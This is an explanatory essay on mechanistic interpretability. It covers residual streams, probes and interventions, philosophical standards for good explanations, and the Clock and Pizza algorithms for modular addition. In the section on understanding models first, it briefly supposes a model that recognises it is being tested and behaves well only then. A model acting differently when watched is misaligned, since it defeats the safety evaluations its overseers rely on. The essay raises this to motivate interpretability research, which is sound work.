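# What counts as a good explanation in mechanistic interpretability, and whether theory must come first

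## What mechanistic interpretability tries to explain, and what "theory first" can mean

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts and causal steps that produce it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. The paper cites Chris Olah, one of the field's founders, who compares the work to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. The field began with image classifiers and turned to language models around 2021. Much of the interest comes from AI safety, because if researchers could see how a model arrives at its answers, they might catch dangerous behaviour that ordinary testing misses.

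Researchers disagree about what makes a mechanistic explanation good and how much theory they need before they start looking for one. The second disagreement is hard to follow because "theory" can mean at least four different things. Telling these meanings apart takes some knowledge of what happens inside a language model.

### From text to prediction

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. For example, given "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a good model should continue with "Austin". Almost all such models are transformers, a network design from 2017.

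The model first turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens it to an information highway. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write the work of one layer as follows, leaving out a step that rescales the numbers:

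$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream as it enters layer $\ell$, and $h_\ell$ is the stream as it leaves.

The term $\mathrm{Attn}$ stands for a set of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head computes a score for every position it can draw on, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and adds information from those positions in those proportions. This is how information about "Dallas" can reach the end of the sentence, where the model makes its prediction.

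The term $\mathrm{MLP}$ (for "multi-layer perceptron") stands for a block of neurons that work on each position separately. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function, which in the original transformer replaces negative totals with zero. Another set of weights determines what the neuron adds to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. Software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the calculation again.

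A network's weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one text to the next. An activation is a number, or list of numbers, that the network computes while processing a particular text. Anyone who has the model on their own computer can print out every weight and activation, which is far more than a neuroscientist can measure in a brain.

Nobody knows how the model works because its weights come from training. A training program starts from arbitrary weights, has the network predict the next token over an enormous body of text, and adjusts each weight in the direction that would have made the correct token more likely. After enough adjustments, the model outputs "Austin". Nobody wrote a rule about state capitals, and nobody knows in advance whether the weights contain anything like one. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive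 of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, borrows Olah's phrase that such systems are "grown more than they are built". He compares the process to growing a plant. The developers choose the architecture, the data and the training method, much as a gardener chooses the water, the light and the trellis, but they don't design the exact structure that results. When they look inside, they find billions of numbers in large tables.

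The training objective also gives little indication of how a model predicts text, as Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. In principle, the model could tally which words tend to follow which, or do something much more structured. In the Dallas example, it could output "Austin" because it memorised a sentence much like the prompt, or because it combined two separate facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin.

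### Reading activations and intervening on them

Researchers can find out more in two basic ways, by reading activations while the model runs or by changing something inside the model and seeing what happens to the output.

The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a very small example of reading, using a network with three neurons. A researcher runs the network on many texts about cats, averages the activations, and gets [0.8, 0, 0.35]. These numbers define a direction in three-dimensional space, which may be the "cat direction". The researcher then measures how closely the activations for each new text align with that direction, using the cosine of the angle between them, where 1 is a perfect match. Activations of [0.9, 0.1, 0.3] score 0.99. Activations of [0.1, 0.9, 0] score only 0.10, so that text is probably about something else.

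A probe is a simple classifier that does this job. Researchers usually train it on labelled examples of cat texts and non-cat texts instead of taking an average, and a real model has thousands of dimensions instead of three, but the weaknesses are the same. As Astral Codex Ten notes, a probe is only as good as the texts used to train it, and the model may represent cats as pets and cats in biology along different directions. A deeper problem is that a probe can detect information the model doesn't use. If a probe for "Texas" responds strongly to the Dallas prompt, someone can read "Texas" off the activations, but the model may not have used "Texas" to get to "Austin".

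Researchers can test this by intervening on the model. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku as it answered a question of this kind. When they replaced the activity corresponding to "Texas" with the activity corresponding to "California", the output changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". This would be very hard to explain if the model had simply memorised the answer. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the total computation, even on short prompts. The model may therefore be using other routes to "Austin" alongside the one the researchers found.

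Ablation is an intervention that removes a part of the model or replaces its activation with a neutral value, such as an average. The additive form of the residual stream makes this easy, since a researcher can leave out one head's contribution. It also makes the results harder to interpret, because every later layer then works on an altered stream, and the change in output combines the direct effect of removing the head with the effects of the resulting changes in later layers. Another intervention uses a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to activations or subtract from them to change the model's behaviour.

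The best-known demonstration of this sort involves the Golden Gate Bridge. As Beckmann and Queloz recount, Anthropic researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that appeared when the model processed mentions of the bridge in several languages or pictures of it. When they fixed the pattern's strength at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge.

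The researchers had found a feature, which is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the network represents internally. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that people use the word both for the thing represented (the bridge) and for whatever represents it (a neuron, or a direction in the space of activations). Early work on image networks found individual neurons for wheels and cars, but Amodei recalls that most neurons in language models looked like a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it appears to respond to several unrelated things. A popular explanation for such neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions.

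A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out one behaviour. The path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" is a small example. Circuits in large models are hard to trace, so much research uses toy models, which are very small networks or networks trained on an artificial task. Researchers can hope to analyse toy models completely, but the findings may not hold for real models.

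Barez and colleagues count an analysis as mechanistic only if it deals with a model's internals and uses interventions to support causal claims. A probe alone doesn't meet that standard, though it can show a researcher where to intervene. They also warn that showing that an intervention changes a behaviour is much weaker than showing exactly which mechanism produces it, a caution that applies to nearly all work in the field. Many disputes about whether an explanation is good concern this difference.

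### Four claims inside "theory must come first"

Someone who says that theory must come first in this field may be making any of four claims. A person can accept one and reject the rest, and serious researchers hold the opposite of each. The claims are partly about how research goes, so examples can count for or against them. The cases that follow test the claims by asking what the researchers had to work with when they began, and whether the lack of anything else hurt them.

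*Standards first* means that one needs a definition of a good explanation before looking for explanations. In the Dallas example, somebody might offer "the model finds the state, and then the state's capital" as the explanation. It is short and fits the Sacramento result, but it leaves out whatever else contributed to the answer and doesn't establish whether the same explanation holds for other cities. Two researchers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether this explanation is good enough.

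Williams and colleagues describe a case where unstated standards affect how researchers read their results. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Depending on its settings, it may return a few broad features or many narrow ones. Researchers often treat this variation as a defect, which assumes that a network has a single true decomposition. Williams and colleagues see no good reason to assume so. Biologists study organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to know, without asking which is the real level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further and write their standards into their definition of the field, which admits only explanations that are, among other things, causal and falsifiable.

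The opposite view is that researchers learn what a good explanation looks like by finding explanations that hold up, and can write down the standards afterwards.

*A theory of networks first.* This claim is about the object of study: one needs a theory of how networks represent and compute before trying to take one apart. Even the three-neuron cat example relies on such a theory, since it assumes that "cat" corresponds to a direction. The general form of the assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong version, every activation is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions,

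$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction for feature $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly that feature is present in the text $x$. A weaker version holds only that some concepts work this way. Barez and colleagues list the linear representation hypothesis and superposition among the field's core hypotheses and say that none of these has a rigorous proof yet. The success of probes and steering vectors supports the weaker version of linearity, while other studies have found representations that do not fit the linear picture. If the strong version is false, a method that breaks activations down into directions will still return directions, and some of them may correspond to nothing the network uses. That is the worry behind this claim. Beckmann and Queloz call the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it has plenty of results and little agreement on a framework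 to put them in.

The opposite view is that this is normal for a young science, in which methods can work before anyone knows why and the theory is developed from the results.

*Concepts first.* One needs clear concepts of belief, goal or deception before searching for them in a model. Williams and colleagues set out the standard philosophical definitions: to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to form a false belief, and to lie is to assert something one does not believe. On these definitions, a model that outputs a false sentence may be lying, but it may also be writing fiction, playing a role or making a mistake. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones would not distinguish these cases. The definitions also require that the model have beliefs and intentions, and philosophers dispute whether it has any. One could drop this requirement and call any persistently misleading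 output deceptive, but then there would be no particular reason to look inside the model for deception.

The opposite view is that a detector that catches harmful behaviour is worth having whatever we call the thing it detects, and that the concepts will get sharper as the measurements improve. Williams and colleagues are closer to this view than the title of their paper suggests. They see little value in pure armchair philosophy, and they want philosophers to be an "ongoing partner" in the experiments rather than to finish the philosophy first.

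*Understanding the model first.* One needs a basic understanding of a model's internals before asking safety questions about it. A general theory of networks would not be enough, just as knowing how neurons fire does not tell you what is going on in a particular brain. Gao (2025), in *An ambitious vision for interpretability*, sets the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work, and argues that such understanding makes it much easier to decide between hypotheses that are hard to tell apart. In safety testing, for example, a model that behaves well may be well behaved, or it may have picked up on signs that it is being tested, and its outputs could look the same in both cases.

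The opposite view, which its supporters call pragmatic interpretability, is that researchers should start from the safety problem and use whatever method measurably helps, even if their understanding stays partial. The disagreement affects which kind of work laboratories fund and staff. Barez and colleagues observe that many studies assume that understanding a model makes it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested.

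In practice people accept some of these claims and reject others, and the slogan "theory first" doesn't make clear which ones they hold. Supporters of the ambitious programme want to understand the model first, but as Barez and colleagues describe it, they would start with loose measures of how good an explanation is and tighten them as methods improve, rather than insist on final standards at the outset. Pragmatic researchers reject the demand for full understanding, but they insist on having a proxy task early, meaning a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a safety goal nobody can test directly yet. The proxy task is also a standard fixed in advance, but it measures usefulness, and a method could meet it without explaining anything.

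## Standards proposed for a good explanation

We might explain how a model gets from Dallas to Austin by saying that it finds the state, and then the state's capital. To judge whether this is a good explanation, people who write about standards for interpretability mostly borrow from philosophers of science, who have argued about explanation for about eighty years.

### Five accounts of explanation

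According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, the modern debate begins with the deductive-nomological model, whose most influential advocate was Carl Hempel ("nomological" means "to do with laws"). In this model, you explain an event by deriving it from a general law and the facts of the case. But some derivations explain nothing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a well-known counterexample. You can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow isn't the reason the pole is that tall.

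Causal accounts fix this by requiring an explanation to cite causes. In the philosopher James Woodward's version, X causes Y if intervening on X would change Y. Shortening the pole would shorten its shadow, but shortening the shadow with a lamp would not change the pole. Interpretability researchers make a similar intervention when they swap "Texas" for "California" inside a model. But most formal causal models work at a single level, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. They can show that the "Texas" activity affects the answer without explaining how thousands of separate numbers together form something worth calling "Texas".

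Mechanistic accounts try to fill that gap. They explain what a system can do by describing its parts, what the parts do, and how they are organised to produce the result together. A clock is a mechanism in this sense, but a heap of sand isn't, because rearranging the grains doesn't change the heap. The main objection is that this description fits far too many explanations, including very bad ones.

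The unificationist account, which goes back to Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher, holds that a good explanation covers many phenomena with a few patterns. *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (2022) describes these as patterns people can reuse to derive one phenomenon after another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use conspiracy theories as a warning about this standard. Such theories meet it extremely well, since a hidden plot can connect any number of unrelated facts.

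Finally, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can analyse an information-processing machine. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers the hardware. A pocket calculator, for example, adds numbers, does so digit by digit with carrying, and runs on transistors. Marr thought one could study the computational level independently of the hardware, but others disagree. In a neural network, researchers can inspect the implementation directly but do not know the algorithm. Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, recalls Marr's complaint that even finding a "grandma neuron", a cell that responds to one's grandmother, would not explain how or why recognition happens. Similarly, matching a direction in a language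 model to a concept does not explain how or why the model represents that concept.

### Which parts, and how much detail

The objection to mechanism is especially relevant to mechanistic interpretability because the field has the word in its name. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) uses the example of a brain cell that releases neurotransmitters at one end when neurotransmitters reach the other. In the textbook explanation, channels in the cell membrane open and let in charged particles, which causes more channels to open, and so on down the cell.

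She then builds three bad explanations that also describe organised parts changing over time. One relies on a slight vibration of the membrane, which always accompanies the signal but has no effect on it. Another divides the cell into four large chunks and reports that each changes the next, which is true but uninformative. The third describes every atom.

All three mistakes are easy to make with a language model. You could cite an activation that correlates with "Texas" but the model never uses, divide eighty layers into four blocks of twenty and report that each block affects the next, or list every multiplication. Interventions catch the first mistake but not the others, because the blocks do affect one another.

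Franklin-Hall reviews the tests philosophers have proposed for telling real parts from arbitrary pieces: different instruments can detect a real part, changing it changes other things, it exists under normal conditions, and it has stable properties. A quarter of a neuron passes all of these tests, at least if "stable" is defined so that textbook parts pass too. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) discusses Craver and Kaplan's rule that at least some variables in an explanation must correspond to actual components and causal structure. A quarter of a neuron would satisfy this rule too. Franklin-Hall concludes that the mechanistic philosophers haven't got much beyond the slogan "some explanations show how things work".

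This problem is mostly philosophical in biology, because biologists can look up in a textbook that ion channels are parts. No such textbook exists for neural networks, so the problem is a practical one here.

### Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition

The most developed attempt to write down standards for the field is a pair of 2025 papers by Kola Ayonrinde, of the UK AI Security Institute, and Louis Jaburi. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* starts from the claim that networks contain implicit explanations. Training data inherit regularities from the world, and a network that does well on new inputs must have learned some of them. The steps it takes from input to output then amount to an explanation of its output, and the researcher's job is to extract that explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this idealised internal explanation the "ur-explanation".

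If that is right, faithfulness can mean something stronger than getting the same answers. Take two programs that multiply small numbers, one by looking up a table and the other by repeated addition. Their outputs agree, so each is a *behaviourally* faithful description of the other. *Explanatory* faithfulness requires the intermediate steps to agree as well. If an explanation $E$ implies activations $s_i$ at layer $i$, and the network actually computes $x_i$, then $E$ is explanatorily faithful to the extent that

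$$s_i \approx x_i \quad \text{at every layer } i,$$

over some chosen set of inputs. "Finds the state, then the capital" doesn't imply any activations until somebody translates it into a specific claim about specific layers, and much of the work (and of the room for error) lies in that translation.

Their definition of a valid mechanistic explanation has four conditions. The explanation must be *model-level*, meaning that it explains the network's next-token probabilities, not the software around the network, such as the sampling method or the tools it can call. It must also be *ontic*, meaning that the things it mentions exist. Their example of a failure is the explanation that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it, which is causal throughout but invalid because there is no aether.

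The explanation must also be *causal-mechanistic*, which here means that it gives an unbroken chain of steps from cause to effect. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" mentions only real things but skips the steps. A correlation between shark attacks and ice cream sales also fails, as does saying that the heart exists to pump blood, because that gives a purpose but no process. Lastly, the explanation must be *falsifiable*. The Dallas explanation meets this standard because it would have counted against the explanation if the model had still answered "Austin" after researchers swapped in California.

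The "no gaps" condition is very hard to meet in practice. Anthropic's method captured only part of the computation, so on a strict reading the Dallas result is only part of a mechanistic explanation. The model-level condition has a different drawback. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that people deal with systems, and that a network's internals may explain little about a system that runs the network in long loops or has many copies of it working together. Concerns about what an AI agent will do with its tools, for example, are about the system.

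Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the "no miracles" argument from philosophy of science to the question of whether a feature is real or, like the aether, doesn't exist. The original argument is that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if they weren't roughly true. Similarly, networks predict new data very well, so their internal representations probably correspond to something in the world. If a researcher's explanation correctly predicts the activations at each layer, and those activations respond to interventions as they should, then the explanation probably matches the ur-explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the statistical tests researchers use in practice may be much too weak to support this.

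The argument shows only that something in a successful network tracks the world. It doesn't show that there is exactly one correct way to divide the network up, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi need for their claim that the ur-explanation is unique. Franklin-Hall's chunks are a problem for that claim, because explanations that divide a system differently can all predict it correctly.

### Whether a human-sized explanation exists

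Even a unique ur-explanation would be of little use if nobody could understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's principle of explanatory optimism is the hope that people can. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. In its weak form, they can understand most of the important behaviour. Both forms would be false if a network relied on a large stock of "alien concepts" that no one could translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that they give no arguments for the principle, and they say that researchers should consider changing direction if someone refutes the weak form.

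Some optimism about explaining networks is reasonable. Networks generalise by exploiting regularities, and regularities make short descriptions possible. Researchers have also extracted compact algorithms from small networks that do arithmetic. A network doesn't have to use our concepts for us to explain it, as long as we can learn the ones it uses.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that an explanation's length should grow more slowly than $N$, the number of parameters (the weights and other numbers that training sets). An explanation could meet this condition and still be far too long for anyone to read. For a model with $10^{12}$ parameters, an explanation of length $\sqrt{N}$ would be a million characters long, or about two novels. One of length $N^{0.9}$, which also grows more slowly than $N$, would be some 63 billion characters long, or more than a hundred thousand novels. *What's your Use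 Case?* raises the related worry that people may be unable or unwilling to formulate intricate causal models of a network, let alone evaluate them.

Memorised facts are also hard to explain briefly. "It looks up the capital" is short, but it doesn't tell you whether the model knows the capital of Kiribati. You need the contents of the table to know that, and a table of unrelated facts has no short summary. Some behaviours have explanations short enough for a person to understand, but a fully accurate explanation of everything a large model does would almost certainly be too long. It is still an open question whether most of a model's behaviour can be explained this way, and nobody has defined "most". Even with a clear definition, explaining most behaviour might not be enough for safety, since a dangerous behaviour could be rare and left out of the explanation.

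### The virtues, and how existing methods score

Many valid explanations are bad, so in their other paper Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask which of two valid explanations one should prefer. They draw on four traditions to collect "explanatory virtues", properties that are supposed to make an explanation more likely to be true.

The Bayesian virtues treat an explanation as something that assigns probabilities to observations. Accuracy is the probability $P(x \mid E)$ that explanation $E$ gives to the data $x$ it was built to fit. Precision is high when an explanation makes narrow, risky predictions, and the prior is the explanation's plausibility given background theory. Accuracy then splits into how well $E$ handles each observation alone (descriptiveness) and how much it gains by connecting them (co-explanation):

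$$\mathrm{CoEx}(E) = \log \frac{P(x \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}$$

Suppose that, in one explanation, a shared component finds the state for both a Dallas prompt and a Miami prompt, but the explanation leaves open whether the component works. It gives each correct answer a probability of 1/2, and the pair also has a probability of 1/2, because the component gets either both right or both wrong. If the model gets both right, the ratio is 1/2 divided by 1/4, which is worth one bit. An explanation with two unrelated memorised answers would give the pair a probability of 1/4 and score zero. Precision splits in the same way, into power and unification, which concern the data an explanation leads you to expect.

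They take accuracy again from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, along with consistency, scope (which they equate with unification), simplicity and fruitfulness. Fruitfulness is success on data that the explainer didn't have, much like performance on a test set in machine learning. Simplicity can mean the number of things an explanation posits, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that generates it, and these measures can rank the same explanations differently.

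The physicist David Deutsch contributes the demand that an explanation be hard to vary, on top of Karl Popper's demand that it be falsifiable. Take the Greek myth in which winter comes because Demeter misses her daughter. It is falsifiable, and the seasons in Australia falsify it, but you could replace Demeter with another goddess and lose nothing. The tilt of the Earth's axis allows no such substitutions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if it is a local maximum of

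$$\mathrm{hv}(E) = \log P(x \mid E) - k(E),$$

where $k$ measures complexity, so that small edits make it either less accurate or more complicated. The formula is a way of trading off accuracy against simplicity, and it inherits the difficulty of choosing a measure of simplicity. The nomological tradition, finally, favours explanations that appeal to general laws, in this case laws about neural networks.

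Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between valid explanations. They grade four methods on how well each takes explanatory virtues into account. All four do well on falsifiability. Clustering, which groups similar inputs and uses a typical member to represent each group, fails the causal-mechanistic condition. Sparse autoencoders partly meet it, but they risk being easy to vary, because some of their features have little effect on the model's output and a researcher can always enlarge the dictionary of features. Circuits meet the causal-mechanistic condition but do poorly on unification, since researchers usually study one circuit at a time. Compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a mathematical guarantee about a model's performance, do best overall, though nobody knows how to scale them to large models.

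None of the first three methods draws on general laws, and compact proofs do so only in part. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare researchers who catalogue features to a biologist who names every species of beetle without learning how they evolved. The grades are two people's judgements on a three-step scale. They apply to methods rather than to particular explanations, so a careful circuit analysis could still be a better explanation than a sloppy proof.

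Bueno and Shalkowski argue, in a paper about metaphysics that draws on the history of science, that theoretical virtues don't indicate truth, and that people often have to assume a theory is true in order to credit it with those virtues. Lombrozo, in *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference*, reports that children and adults favour simple and broad explanations, especially when they lack direct evidence about probabilities. A researcher's preference for a tidy circuit may therefore reflect the researcher's psychology more than the network's workings. But explanations are easier to check in interpretability than in metaphysics. Anyone with the weights can use a simple explanation to predict the effect of an intervention nobody has tried, then run the intervention.

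Agreeing on the virtues of a good explanation also doesn't make results comparable. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues describe two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found both partly right, but methodological inconsistencies made the two papers impossible to compare. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues want shared guidelines and continuous collaborative review. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) propose axioms instead. They call the existing notion of a mechanistic interpretation "often ad-hoc" and adapt ideas from the analysis of computer programs to define it formally.

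### Different questions about the same network

Some apparent disagreements about the quality of an explanation come from people answering different questions. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, sorts explanations along four axes: level of organisation, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalisation. It uses these axes to map research on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, and on grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right.

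Grokking shows why temporal scope belongs on the list. An explanation of it can describe the algorithm the finished network uses, or cover why training moved the network from memorising to that algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite an example of each. They regard the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found in a small arithmetic network as explanatorily faithful. Varma and colleagues explain the change during training by the relative efficiency of competing circuits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi classify this explanation as non-ontic because it rests on a hypothesised efficiency measure, so by their definition it isn't mechanistic interpretability. It still addresses why the network changed, which the algorithm alone doesn't explain.

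The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science draws the same distinction for people, separating how children develop the ability to recall events from how a brain stores them. An earlier scheme, *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (2021), sorted explanations by specificity and by whether they are mechanistic or social, but had no axis for time. Trott (2026), in *How a model got its weights*, argues for studying training itself. The four axes help readers see that two explanations of grokking needn't compete, but they don't help them choose between contradictory explanations that occupy the same position.

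### Standards that conflict

Some of the standards conflict even when everyone is asking the same question. If the model given the Dallas prompt has ten billion weights, a complete record of its calculation contains roughly ten billion multiplications for every token. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this record the "straightforward explanation", and it meets all four of their conditions for validity. It is perfectly accurate and complete, but it is unreadable and makes no predictions about the next prompt.

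One explanation of how a model reaches "Austin" is that it finds the state, then the capital. This is short and suggests what should happen if the model is asked about Miami instead. Adding the other routes to "Austin" makes the explanation more complete but harder to read. Researchers who test circuits by ablation face the same conflict. They want a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, includes everything relevant and contains nothing superfluous, but they often can't have all three.

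How much detail an explanation needs depends on what it is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision", and add that someone must also choose how to measure precision. An engineer who wants to correct a wrong capital may need only the one-line version. An auditor who has to guarantee that a model will never do something needs to know about the other routes, including those that almost never matter.

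## Small networks that do arithmetic, and rival explanations of the same weights

Standards for explanations should be easiest to apply to a very small network with a simple task, because researchers can check every possible input. In the best-known example, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add whole numbers modulo 113, so totals start again from 0 when they reach 113, much as the hours on a clock start again after 12. The network has four attention heads and 512 neurons. It has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, and the researchers trained it on 30% of them.

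The network soon got all the training questions right but did badly on the rest. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. This delayed improvement is called grokking, and Nanda and colleagues wanted to know what had changed inside the network.

### Addition on a circle

They found that the network places the numbers 0 to 112 around several circles, each with its own frequency $k$, and turns addition into rotation. Adding one moves you $k/113$ of the way round, so the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The network represents this position by two coordinates, $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$.

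To add $a$ and $b$, the network has to get from their coordinates to those of $a+b$. The attention heads and neurons do this with two identities from school trigonometry. If $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$ are the angles of the two numbers, then

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

The last weights in the network then give each candidate answer $c$ the score

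$$\cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c) = \cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

We can do 3 + 5 modulo 7 by hand. The total is 8, so the answer should be 1. With $k = 1$, each step is a seventh of a circle, or about 51.4°. The number 3 sits at 154.3°, with coordinates (−0.901, 0.434), and 5 sits at 257.1°, with coordinates (−0.223, −0.975). The first identity gives (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) = 0.623, and the second gives (0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975) = 0.782. The point (0.623, 0.782) is at 51.4°, which is where the number 1 sits. The scores are:

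| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

With modulus 113, one circle isn't enough, because the closest wrong answers score 0.998, and the right answer scores 1. But the closest wrong answers differ from circle to circle. At frequency 14 they are 8 away from the right answer (8 × 14 is 112, one short of a full turn), and at frequency 35 they are 42 away. The network adds up the scores from five circles, and only the right answer scores 1 on all of them.

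### The evidence, and what it explained about grokking

The first clue was that activations throughout the network rose and fell regularly as the inputs increased. A Fourier transform splits such a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Nanda and colleagues applied this transform to the weights that encode the input numbers and found that only six of the 56 possible frequencies were non-negligible. The later parts of the network used five of these: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

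They then checked the algorithm's steps. The weights from the neurons to the scores consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, with an error below 0.55%. Along the matching directions in the neurons' activations, they found $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$, as the algorithm requires. These terms accounted for over 90% of the variation.

The ablations are the most convincing part. The loss, the penalty that training minimises, is near zero when a network gives the right answer almost all the probability, and this network's loss was about $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$. Keeping only the five frequencies in the scores cut the loss by 70%, so the rest was noise that made the network slightly worse. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' output raised the loss to 5.27, worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability.

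The identities need multiplication, but each neuron only adds up its inputs and replaces negative totals with zero, an operation called ReLU. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues didn't explain how such neurons produce the required values. It argues that the neurons together carry out numerical integration, much like estimating the area under a curve by adding up strips. Nanda and colleagues' celebrated explanation was therefore incomplete for almost two years under the "no gaps" condition in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition.

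It still explained a lot about grokking. Nanda and colleagues defined two measures for saved copies of the network from earlier in training. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the scores, and it shows how well the circular algorithm works at that point in training. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training questions when only those five frequencies are removed, and it shows how much the network still relies on memorised answers.

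For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the answers. From then until about pass 9,400 it built the circular algorithm, while its accuracy on new questions hardly moved. Over the next few thousand passes it lost the memorised answers, and it suddenly began to do well on new questions. The cause seems to be weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training. The circular algorithm works with smaller weights than memorisation does, and without weight decay or a similar pressure the networks didn't grok at all.

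So the sudden jump came at the end of a gradual process. This matters for safety, a concern of Nanda and colleagues, because new abilities that appear without warning are hard to prepare for. But calculating either measure requires knowing which frequencies the finished network uses. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and apply them retroactively. Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when the jump will come.

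Varma and colleagues proposed that an efficient circuit displaces a less efficient one during training. Barez and colleagues report that this account predicted two new phenomena, "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising, and "semi-grokking", in which it generalises only partly. Experiments confirmed both. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) examines why a network ends up with some frequencies and not others. In the two-layer networks it studies, frequencies compete within each neuron, and which one wins depends on how strong and how well aligned each was before training.

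### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the algorithm above the Clock and asked whether similar networks always learn it. They compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention was constant across inputs, on addition modulo 59. The Clock has to multiply coordinates of $a$ by coordinates of $b$, which attention makes easy. The network with constant attention still learned to add well.

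It used what they named the Pizza algorithm, which starts from the same circles but averages the two points. Take modulus 7 again, and the pairs 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6, whose answer is always 1. If you mark the point halfway between the two numbers in each pair, all three points lie on a single line through the centre of the circle. Every answer has its own line, so the network only needs to work out which line the midpoint is on. It can do that with absolute values, which treat the two ends of a line alike and which ReLU neurons produce easily. The scores come out as

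$$|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)| \cdot \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. This distance is 1 for 4 + 4, 0.62 for 3 + 5 and 0.22 for 2 + 6. A Pizza network, unlike a Clock network, should therefore separate the answers less clearly when its inputs are on nearly opposite sides of the circle.

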